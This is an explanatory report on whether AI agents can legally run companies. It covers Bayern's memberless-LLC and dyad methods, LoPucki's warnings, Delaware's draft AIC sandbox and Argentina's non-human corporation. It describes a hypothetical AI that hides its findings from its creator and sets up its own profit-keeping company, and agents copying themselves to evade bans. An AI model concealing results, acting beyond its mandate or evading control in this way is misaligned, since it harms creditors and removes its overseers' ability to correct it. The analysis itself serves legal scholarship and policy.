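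Signing the convention does not bind a state to its duties, and the convention is not yet in force. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. Even if four more parties ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

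It also leaves governments much choice in how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to them, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would meet its obligations for private companies through the AI Act, possibly with other EU law contributing. Because the AI Act's main duties do not apply to the trading company, ratification alone will do little for its creditors in France.

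Anything stronger looks unlikely. In Chatham House's assessment, the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wished, and China cannot let inspectors see confidential model weights and training processes. Each also hopes that more advanced AI will give it a lasting strategic advantage. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but the UN works by consensus and generally cannot override its members. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation.

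Most of these obstacles concern the development of powerful models. A rule about who can manage a company would not require anyone to inspect model weights, so China's main objection would not apply, and company registers have little strategic value. Agreeing on such a rule may therefore be easier than agreeing on frontier AI. The harder obstacle is probably commercial, because a government that attracts fees and investment by registering lightly regulated companies has a reason not to join.

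Countries are also forming groups. Görgen reports that in July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, while the United States was building its own arrangements through executive orders and company proposals. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, proposed a forum led by Washington that would give access to the technology only to those who follow its standards. Lancieri and colleagues had predicted clubs of countries with similar interests. A club can make arbitrage harder among its members, but founders can still avoid its rules if even one suitable country stays outside it.

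### Washington and the states

The United States has a similar conflict within its own borders. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he objected that differing state laws make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some of them regulate conduct outside the state. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

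An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has raised this objection to each federal move of the past year. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power either.

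The dispute over Colorado's law might have tested the administration's position in court. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. But Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states, so a ruling might have left the argument about borders undecided. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people.

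Congress can override state law, and two of its members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have been drafting a bill to do so. Their FRONTIER Act, covered in June by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan called for a weaker override that would leave more protective state laws standing. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the new Congress could produce a federal standard without ending the differences between states.

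A state law requiring companies to have human managers would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. The bill would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users, and such a requirement could count as either. Illinois's audit requirement for developers is much closer to what the bill would restrict. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* notes that Trump's order does not deal with the legal status of AI. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota already forbid their public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person.

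### What one jurisdiction can do alone

Large markets can set rules for foreign firms that want to sell in them. Apple changed its chargers worldwide because Europe was too valuable to lose and making two versions was not worth the trouble. In AI the evidence is mixed. Chatham House thinks the Brussels effect has "yet to materialize", and Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Yet most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, and even the delayed launches suggest that large companies take European law seriously.

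Many harms from agents are also local. California could enforce its employment and consumer laws at Andon Market without a treaty, even if the agent's model ran on a server abroad, because the staff, stock and customers are in the state. The same is true of most businesses that need premises, deliveries or licences. Enforcement is harder in online trading, software and finance, because an agent can do nearly all the work with no people or assets in the customer's country.

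Another argument for local law is that governments learn from one another's attempts. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that Illinois took parts of its frontier AI law from California and New York, then added independent audits. Legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite the executive order. A worldwide rule fixed in 2024 would have been written before any agent had run a shop on Union Street, and changing it would have required many governments to agree, whereas Colorado changed its approach in one legislative session.

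This evidence suggests that territorial law works fairly well on firms with customers, staff or money they want to keep in the territory, but badly on firms whose owners can take money from a distance and abandon the company when claims arrive. Replacing duties on developers with a requirement of human approval would not fix this weakness in reach and enforcement, because it would not give a court power over a server or bank account abroad.

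A human-approval rule has one practical advantage over a fine, which is that a registry can enforce it without having to catch anyone. If a new company doesn't legally exist until a human approves it, the registry can reject the application and a bank can refuse to open the account. But a registry controls only the applications it receives. If France required human approval for every new company, the founders could still form theirs in a country that didn't, and their agent could keep taking deposits from French customers through its website.

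## Can an AI system already own property or run a company?

A company may end up with no human running it, even in a country that requires a human founder, because the founder can leave once the registry has approved the application. Some American lawyers think company law already allows this. The AI agent left in charge would own nothing, but it would decide what the company bought, sold and signed.

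### Controlling money without owning it

An agent can control money without a company. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer from it. The computers that run the currency check the signature, but not who or what produced it. If the trading company's three founders gave their agent the key to a wallet holding $50,000, the agent could spend all of it without a bank's permission.

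The agent would still not own the wallet's contents, because it is not a legal person. Legal title, the right that courts will enforce against other people, would stay with the founders or their company. A thief who copies the key can empty the wallet without acquiring title, and giving the key to an agent doesn't transfer title either. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, the lawyer Hoppe (2026) sees this mismatch between the power to pay and legal responsibility for the payment as the problem with agents' wallets.

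An AI system that controls property without legally owning it faces practical limits. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) imagines a program that encrypts people's files and collects a ransom in bitcoin. The program could receive the money, but on its own it could not lease a building, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but using a false identity is a crime, and someone might discover the deception. If the program controlled a company, it could do all these things under a lawful identity.

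### A company without members

The best-known method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its internal rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as an autonomous system decides.
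3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any rights in its software to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, and the dispute is about the fourth. Companies already let software calculate what they owe people, and courts enforce the result if the contract provides for it.

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under it, a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this limit, since it is not on the act's list of rules that no agreement may alter. New York's statute is more explicit, allowing a memberless company 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern sees nothing to stop the agreement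 from making that period indefinite.

Even after dissolution, the company would continue to exist while someone settled its affairs, which can take years. Bayern thinks software could direct that process too.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's other method avoids the problem of having no members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software. The founder then makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day period never starts. LoPucki calls the pair a "dyad". LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the rules on memberless companies, but accepts that a dyad would probably work under the LLC laws of all or nearly all American states.

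A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. In Bayern's most extreme example, 1,000 strangers each receive a small payment to become members, and any change needs 990 votes, so eleven refusals block it. The founder pays twenty members to vote no every time. Four friends who wanted the software left alone could get much the same result by requiring unanimous votes. Someone willing to lie could name a member who doesn't exist, since operating agreements are usually private and a registry may never receive one.

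People can still sue the company, and the state can tax it, regulate it or seek to dissolve it. The company would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit usually loses by default.

### Would a court allow it?

No court appears to have ruled on either the memberless company or the dyad. Bayern discussed a legal challenge as a hypothetical in 2019. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) still describes the lawfulness of a company without legal persons behind it as uncertain beyond the 90 days. A test may come from Europe. Brensing (2026), who favours legal personhood for AI, reports that a pilot using EU limited companies is under development.

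The lawyer Matthew Scherer makes the most detailed objections. He argues that a company with no members stops being an LLC under New York's statute, because the statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". References to members and managers throughout such laws also suggest that legislators expected people to be in charge. The simpler argument underlying these is that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it.

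Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a rule that expressly provides for a period without members. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires". Virginia even lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Lawyers use this to prepare "shelf" companies for later sale. Those companies are meant to have an owner eventually, though, so they are weak evidence that legislators would accept a company that never has one.

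Bayern responds to the charge of absurdity by considering what a judge would do. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. Nobody has cheated them, so it is hard to see what they could sue for. Cancelling the sale might give the seller a windfall. Bayern also points out that lawyers once thought one-person companies improper, but such companies are now routine.

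The house is an easy example because nobody has lost anything. If the trading company's founders had used either method, its creditors would have a much stronger legal case. They are owed $2 million, so they have a reason to sue, and they need not ask a judge to cancel every past sale. They could argue that the founders never really gave up control and should pay, or ask the court to put a human receiver in charge. A judge could agree to either without deciding whether a company can exist without members. Bayern's reading of the statutes is persuasive, but it is a less reliable guide to what a judge would do for unpaid creditors.

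### LoPucki's warning

LoPucki thinks Bayern's methods are dangerous because they would work. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as one in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. Bayern had argued that such an entity adds little risk, since software can already do most of the same things with one willing person's help. LoPucki replies that the willing person is a safeguard. Most people refuse to do some things, even for money, and the police can arrest them. An algorithm may have no sympathy for its victims, and a prison sentence cannot deter it. LoPucki therefore expects these entities to do best in crime, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people.

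They would also be easy to copy. LoPucki found that forming a company could take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, depending on the place. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90% chance of banning such entities, an algorithm with a company in each would keep one on average. If the decisions were independent, the chance of keeping at least one would be about 65%. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a similar warning from two researchers.

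Registries would have trouble finding these companies, because most American states did not ask who owned or controlled the companies they registered. LoPucki thought a bill to require disclosure was unlikely to pass. Congress did pass such a law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

The warning is a forecast, and its account of crime by ownerless companies is based on reasoning about incentives, not on cases. Human criminals also use anonymous companies, and many are beyond the reach of local police. The argument about copying is harder to dismiss. A second copy of an agent needs only a server and a filing fee to run another company, whereas a second human-run company needs another manager or has to share the first one, who may lead investigators to both companies.

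### Why one permissive state may be enough

If New York accepted memberless companies and California did not, a New York company could probably still operate in California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the place where a company was formed governs internal matters such as who its members are and who may act for it. The US Supreme Court said in 1982 that "only one State should have the authority to regulate a corporation's internal affairs". Otherwise, a company operating in all fifty states might have to follow a different rule in each for electing its board.

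The doctrine can make a court accept an arrangement that its own state forbids. Delaware does not let a subsidiary vote the shares it holds in its controlling parent. LoPucki describes a 1987 case in which the parent was Panamanian, so Delaware's highest court applied Panama's law and allowed the vote. This is why Bayern thinks one permissive state would be enough for the whole country.

California would keep its power over the company's outward conduct, including sales, employment and tax. It could also require the company to register before doing business there. But *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes that companies often fail to register, and that the main penalty is usually being unable to sue in the state's courts until they do.

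State bans on AI personhood may not help much either, because both of Bayern's methods require an official to recognise only an LLC, not an AI system, as a person. Officials recognise LLCs every day and may not know that software runs this one.

### Rules that demand a human

Many other forms of company do require a human in some role. Delaware's corporation statute provides for a board of directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", and Bayern thought rules like this precluded an autonomous corporation. LoPucki disagreed, because another part of the statute lets a corporation's founding document replace management by the board. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a founding document that replaced the board with a company called BA 230 LLC. Delaware issued the charter, which shows that the registry would accept the document, though a court might still reject the arrangement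 in a dispute.

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) compared the European rules. The table combines its findings with the American ones.

| Form | Human required | What might still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| American LLC | None, on Bayern's reading | Software governs through the operating agreement |
| Delaware corporation | Every director, if there is a board | Another company manages it in place of a board |
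| UK company | At least one director | Software makes decisions that the director formally adopts |
| UK limited liability partnership | None directly; it needs two members, which can be companies | The members agree to adopt the software's acts as the partnership's own |
| German GmbH | Every director | The company may briefly have no members, but still needs a human director |
| Swiss stock corporation | Every director, with a minimum of one | Software runs the business while the director remains responsible |

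A requirement for human involvement can cover one legal form but not another. If both members of a UK partnership are UK companies, each must have a human director, but if they are American LLCs arranged as a dyad, there may be no human at any level.

Switzerland's rule requires more than a director's name on a form. Bayern and colleagues think Swiss courts might hold directors who left management to software liable for its decisions as if they had made them. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, but a creditor would still have a person to sue.

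Elsewhere, the human director may do very little. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors who sign what they are told to, the busiest of whom have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Someone working 2,000 hours a year could give each of those companies at most half an hour a year. An AI agent with a budget could hire such a director as easily as a human owner could, so a rule requiring a human director does not by itself ensure that a human does much more than sign documents.

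### Companies run by blockchain code

Several governments have given legal form to organisations run partly by code. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, people usually vote with digital tokens. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, then carry out the result, for example by paying a grant from a shared fund. Without a legal form, the token holders risk unlimited liability as partners. In 2023, a federal court in California allowed a claim on that theory to go ahead.

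In 2018, Vermont passed an early law that lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Wyoming followed in 2021 with a special type of LLC for DAOs. Its management can include smart contracts, but it must be possible to update them. Tennessee's version can be managed by its members or by smart contract. Any "person" may form one, and Tennessee's general definitions of that word include companies, so one such organisation could probably create another. Utah treats a DAO as a separate kind of legal entity rather than a type of LLC. A 2022 law in the Marshall Islands lets both for-profit and non-profit DAOs register as LLCs.

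These laws recognise the organisation, not its code, as a legal person and give its members limited liability. Utah has both a DAO law and a ban on recognising AI personhood. Most smart contracts are much simpler than AI agents because they follow rules that somebody wrote in advance.

Even so, an agent could gain influence through a DAO. The voting program normally checks which wallet holds a token, not whether a human controls the wallet. An agent with enough tokens could therefore outvote the human members, even though it would not legally own the tokens. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal that would go further by creating a company specifically for an AI agent. The company would be able to sign contracts, own property and be sued.

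### Agents with no identifiable owner

An agent may have no known owner. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* lists several ways this could happen. An operator might deliberately release an agent, or die while it is still running. Agents might also create other agents until nobody can trace the latest one to the person who started the first.

Fagan asks who should own such agents and their earnings. In the main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds Orphan AI to search patent records for inventions that could link existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds promising inventions but does not report them. Instead, it sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., uses the inventions to sell medical diagnostic software, and keeps the proceeds. Fagan thinks current law would probably prevent Orphan, Inc. from lasting, but supposes for the sake of argument that the law has changed.

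Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. and its profits to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which the owner of one thing also owns something closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Parent's contribution was more fundamental because Orphan AI would not exist without it. Companies would also invest less in such tools if they could not keep the results. Fagan adds that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI did, meaning liable even if Parent had taken every reasonable care.

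Accession is of little use if nobody can trace the agent to Parent. If the agent is on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would make that firm its owner. If it is in a large commercial cloud, the first person to gain decrypted access would own it, as a hunter owns a wild animal by catching it. The aim is to find someone who will maintain the agent, pay its taxes and take responsibility for its conduct. If gaining access would cost more than the agent was worth, or if the agent was doing harm, a government or charity could offer a bounty. This would require a change in the law, because breaking into someone else's cloud account is generally a crime.

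This could work well for an abandoned agent with a profitable business and few debts, but it would work badly for the trading company's agent if the founders had vanished. A finder would not claim the agent if that meant taking on $2 million of debt to obtain $30,000, and letting the finder take the money without the debt would leave the creditors worse off. A bounty might persuade someone to shut the agent down, but it would not pay the creditors. The comparison with a wild animal also fails if the agent has copied itself, because the other copies could keep trading after one was caught.

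## What would Delaware and Argentina allow AI-run companies to do?

The memberless company and the dyad depend on readings of company law that no court has tested. Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to remove that doubt by deliberately creating AI-run companies, which are legally recognised companies in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions. Delaware's choice would matter far outside the state because, under the internal affairs doctrine, other states would normally accept its rules on who may manage businesses registered there. Quinn puts the number of those businesses at nearly 2.3 million, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

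### The status of Delaware's draft

Delaware's plan began with a 2025 joint resolution on an AI "sandbox", a trial in which regulators relax some rules for a few supervised companies. Officials acknowledged in the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) that the sandbox would need legislation. So far that legislation is only a draft dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), which has no sponsor or bill number.

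Nobody had introduced the Delaware bill in the legislature as of 19 November, according to Quinn. One news report said the bill had cleared a subcommittee, but this was the sandbox subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), a state body separate from the legislature. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that the General Assembly would not consider the proposal until 2027. To pass, the bill will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house, because it would impose a new tax of $1,000 a year on each company.

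### A 30-month trial

The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, and allow it only inside the trial. The law would expire 36 months after enactment, with up to six months for preparation and 30 for the trial. Each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months. If the governor signed the bill in March 2027, the trial would end by March 2030.

A committee with ten voting members would choose the participants, normally within 30 days of an application. The secretary of state would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission would also vote. The governor and the secretary of state would appoint the other six. Four legislators would attend without voting.

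An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether that included running a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do it in the real world.

Applicants could also ask for exemptions from particular state laws, regulations and licences. The agency responsible for a rule could veto an exemption from it, and nobody could be exempt from criminal or consumer protection law. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the body that proposed the draft, and another member told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which rules applicants would want to be exempt from.

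Participants in the trial may test their business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Taken literally, the draft would let an AIC sell sensors to a factory but not a candle to a shopper, so Andon Market could not take part with its present customers. The drafters may not have intended this, since they also want AICs to tell counterparties how to make consumer protection complaints to the attorney general.

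### One member and a manager that must be software

Every AIC would have one member, its owner. The company chapter of the draft allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But only entities formed in Delaware may apply to join the trial, and the successful applicant must be the member. During the trial, a person who wanted an AIC would first have to form a Delaware entity, such as an LLC, to own it.

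An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest version of Bayern's dyad. A longer loop might still be possible. A founder's LLC could form an AIC, and the founder could later make that AIC the LLC's only member. The draft requires a public filing to name any new owner of the AIC, but it has no similar rule for a new owner of the LLC that owns it. The committee could refuse an applicant who proposed such a loop, and could probably remove one who created it later, if it found out.

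The draft requires the member to name an individual as its representative, who must accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. Each AIC also needs a registered agent, a person or firm that receives lawsuits on its behalf. The registered agent must have a staffed office in the state and more than 50 clients that are not AICs. These requirements would deal with Hadfield's complaint that an AI agent's customers may have nobody to serve with a lawsuit, but the representative would not owe the company's debts.

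The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Delaware requires the directors of its corporations to be human, but a court could dissolve an AIC for going 30 days without an AI agent. If the agent stopped working, the member would run the business until choosing a replacement.

Otherwise the agent would run the business and keep a signed record of everything it did. The member could change the agent's training and abilities, take profits out and close the company. Under the draft, only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights, although Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits.

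### What the agent knows and intends

Fraud normally requires somebody to know that a statement is false and to intend another person to rely on it. These requirements are hard to apply when software made the statement, because the law does not recognise software as knowing or intending anything. The draft addresses this with presumptions in § 81-103.

The first concerns knowledge. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. Suppose an agent tells a supplier that it has customers waiting for 10,000 sensors, when its records show orders for only 200. The agent has the records, so the court would presume it knew the statement was false.

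Second, a court would presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequence that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. Such a person would foresee that a supplier misled about demand might not get paid.

These rules are in some ways stricter than those for a human manager. A model trained on much of the public internet could "derive" a vast number of facts, including patents and safety warnings that no manager has read. The draft is also unclear on whether the company could rebut the presumption about knowledge. For the same facts, one subsection uses "presumed", which usually allows contrary evidence, while another uses "is deemed to know", which usually does not.

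Both presumptions help a victim win against the company, but they don't apply to the member who owns it. A supplier that wanted to recover money from the member would have to prove what the member knew.

### The liability shield

Under § 81-303, an AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. As with an ordinary LLC, membership alone does not make the member liable for them. The draft also prevents creditors from holding the member liable on the grounds that the AIC was only the member's instrument or acted as its agent, but only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it did the act in question.

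To be adequately capitalised, a company must have enough capital for what it does and be able to stay in business and pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum, which the draft doesn't specify. If the minimum were $100,000, a company that owed $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets.

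Even if the company is adequately capitalised, the member is liable if the member used it for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the purpose stated in the company's public filing. The member can also still be liable under other laws for the member's own conduct.

### An agent defrauds a supplier

Suppose Founders LLC owns Parts AIC, which has $250,000 in cash and no debts, and the minimum capital is $100,000. The agent tells the lie about 10,000 waiting customers, and the supplier delivers $400,000 of sensors on credit. The company then has assets of $650,000 and needs more than $500,000, so it is adequately capitalised. The price of sensors collapses, and the agent sells them all for $50,000. Parts AIC now has $300,000 and owes $400,000.

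Parts AIC pays first. The presumptions make it fairly easy to show that it committed fraud, and if it has no other creditors, the supplier gets nearly all of the $300,000. Whether Founders LLC owes the remaining $100,000 depends mostly on its own conduct.

| What Founders LLC did | Does it owe the missing $100,000? |
|---|---|
| It told the agent to mislead suppliers | Yes, because it used the company for fraud |
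| It read records of earlier lies and left the agent running | Probably, although it could argue that failing to stop a fraud is different from using the company to commit one |
| It set the agent up carelessly but knew nothing of any lies | Perhaps, under ordinary negligence law, though claims for purely financial losses often fail |
| It neither knew nor had reason to know | No under § 81-303, but possibly yes under a separate duty to add capital |

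The supplier's best argument in the second case may be the exception for business outside the stated purpose. An AIC's purpose must be lawful, so fraud arguably always falls outside it, and a member that should have known of the fraud would then be liable. Founders LLC would answer that it formed the company to buy sensors. The draft's definition of a wilful violation also helps the supplier, because it includes cases where the wrongdoer should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

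The duty in the last row could make the member cover the company's debts even when the member did nothing wrong. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty on the company's behalf. Parts AIC needs more than $500,000 and has $300,000, so Founders LLC would have to put in slightly more than $200,000, which is enough to pay the supplier in full.

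If courts enforced the duty in this way, the member of an AIC would have almost no limited liability. But § 81-303 also protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". Founders LLC could add that it is entitled to dissolve Parts AIC, and that after a dissolution creditors can recover from the member only the assets that the company paid out to it. A judge would have to decide which provision prevails, unless the legislature settled the point before passing the bill.

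Even if the supplier won its case against the member, it might recover little. Founders LLC also has limited liability, so the supplier could not normally reach its owners' savings. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the draft does not explicitly require it to remain so. If the owners of Founders LLC had spent the profits by the time the supplier sued, the company would have no money to meet its duty to add capital.

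### Shutting an agent down

Each applicant must swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent, and must describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The secretary of state, or someone the secretary appoints, could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, a deceptive practice, activity outside the approved test or harm to the state's interests. A creditor or the attorney general could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the company.

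Dissolving a company would not necessarily stop its software, however. The state could not switch the software off itself, so it would depend on the participant to do so. A dissolved AIC may also continue trading for a reasonable time if that makes its assets worth more. This is sensible when the company has a warehouse of sensors to sell, but less so when officials dissolved it because they distrusted the agent that would handle the sale.

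### What the public and the courts could see

Records that participants give to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. Complaints and investigation results would not become public if they were passed to another agency. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but earlier reports would be optional.

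Court review would be similarly limited, because nobody could appeal against the committee's decision to admit, reject or suspend an applicant. A supplier that thought the committee had admitted a reckless company could sue the company over the supplier's own losses, but could not challenge the admission.

Such a lawsuit would have to be filed in Delaware. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose its owner's name, the liability shield, the end date of the test and that the state does not endorse it. A counterparty that goes ahead after this disclosure is deemed to have agreed that only the Court of Chancery may hear disputes over the transaction. Against a French supplier with a $5,000 invoice, this rule may protect the company almost as well as immunity would. Appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the state's Supreme Court, whose chief justice, or a designee, would sit on the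 committee that admitted the company.

### The case for the AIC

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argued for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, published in *Fortune*. Both are involved in the proposal. John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework and may gain customers if it becomes law. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would run the trial, chair its committee and set the minimum capital.

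They begin from a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which argues that some states' laws do not clearly bar a company run entirely by an AI agent. They think a ban would fail and push the activity offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. If an agent works through a recognised company, its victims have a defined entity to sue, with money set aside and officials who can step in. They add that the modern corporation and other now familiar legal forms were controversial when new.

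This argument is persuasive when the alternative is one of Bayern's ownerless LLCs. An ordinary Delaware LLC needs no minimum capital and no log of its agent's decisions, and the founder of an ownerless one has left. An AIC would have minimum capital, a decision log and a founder who hasn't left, so a creditor would be better off with it.

The AIC compares less well with a firm that uses an agent under its own name. If Luna cheated a supplier today, the supplier could sue Andon Labs and recover from any of the lab's assets. If Luna managed an AIC owned by Andon Labs, the supplier could normally recover only from the AIC's assets. Callahan told a June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. But a large bank and its customers are easy to find and can usually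 pay, and under current rules a court would normally attribute an agent's trades to whoever was using it.

The draft would also leave founders free to use alternatives, such as putting an agent in charge of an LLC. Anyone who wanted to hide would presumably do so, because the AIC application would include names, past convictions and proof of capital. The trial would therefore test the AIC mainly on careful firms that are willing to be watched. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez as hoping to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into the state's permanent law. Evidence from the trial would be useful, but it would be weaker support for that move, because less careful founders could then use the AIC too.

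Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". The trial itself would raise very little, since even 1,000 AICs would pay only $1 million in annual tax, or 0.05% of what Delaware already collects from companies. But a permanent form that spread as widely as the LLC could bring in far more, which gives the state a reason to judge its own trial favorably.

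### Opposition in Washington

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The title of the committee's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, included the phrases "Potential for Harm" and "Lack of Transparency". Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

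The question about industry is reasonable. Spotlight Delaware could not find out whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative. Comer will probably not pursue the question himself, because Democrats take over the House and its committees in January.

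TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* the liability shield was excessively generous and its justification underdeveloped. Whether it is generous depends on the duty to add capital. If creditors can enforce that duty in full, a member of an AIC has less protection than the owner of any ordinary LLC. If they cannot, Baker has a point, because the shield would then block claims that the agent was acting for its owner. Creditors would naturally make that claim when an owner has set an agent to work and collected the profits.

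### Argentina's non-human corporation

The Argentine bill, which is before the Senate, uses the term "non-human corporation" for the company without human shareholders that President Milei has offered investors. Delaware would put software in the manager's place but require an owner outside the AIC, whereas an Argentine non-human corporation could have neither human managers nor human owners. Without human owners, it would resemble Bayern's memberless LLC, except that a legislature would have explicitly approved it.

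The company would still need a human legal representative. In countries with Argentina's type of legal system, this is usually the person whose signature binds the company and who deals with courts and officials on its behalf. A supplier that wants to sue, or a tax office, would therefore have a person to contact. But a person can sign for a company without controlling it, as LoPucki's nominee directors with their thousands of companies show, and signing does not normally make that person responsible for the company's debts.

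The promoter, the person who sets up the company, would reportedly have unlimited liability. If that liability covers everything the company later owes, it protects creditors much more than anything in Delaware's draft. In many countries, however, a promoter is personally liable mainly for what happens before the company is registered. A promoter liable only for that period could register the company, leave it to an agent and owe nothing for what the agent did afterwards.

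The rest of the offer to investors suggests that Milei's reasons are economic. A poorer country has few other ways to compete with California for AI firms, and Argentina benefits if the companies hire people or pay tax locally.

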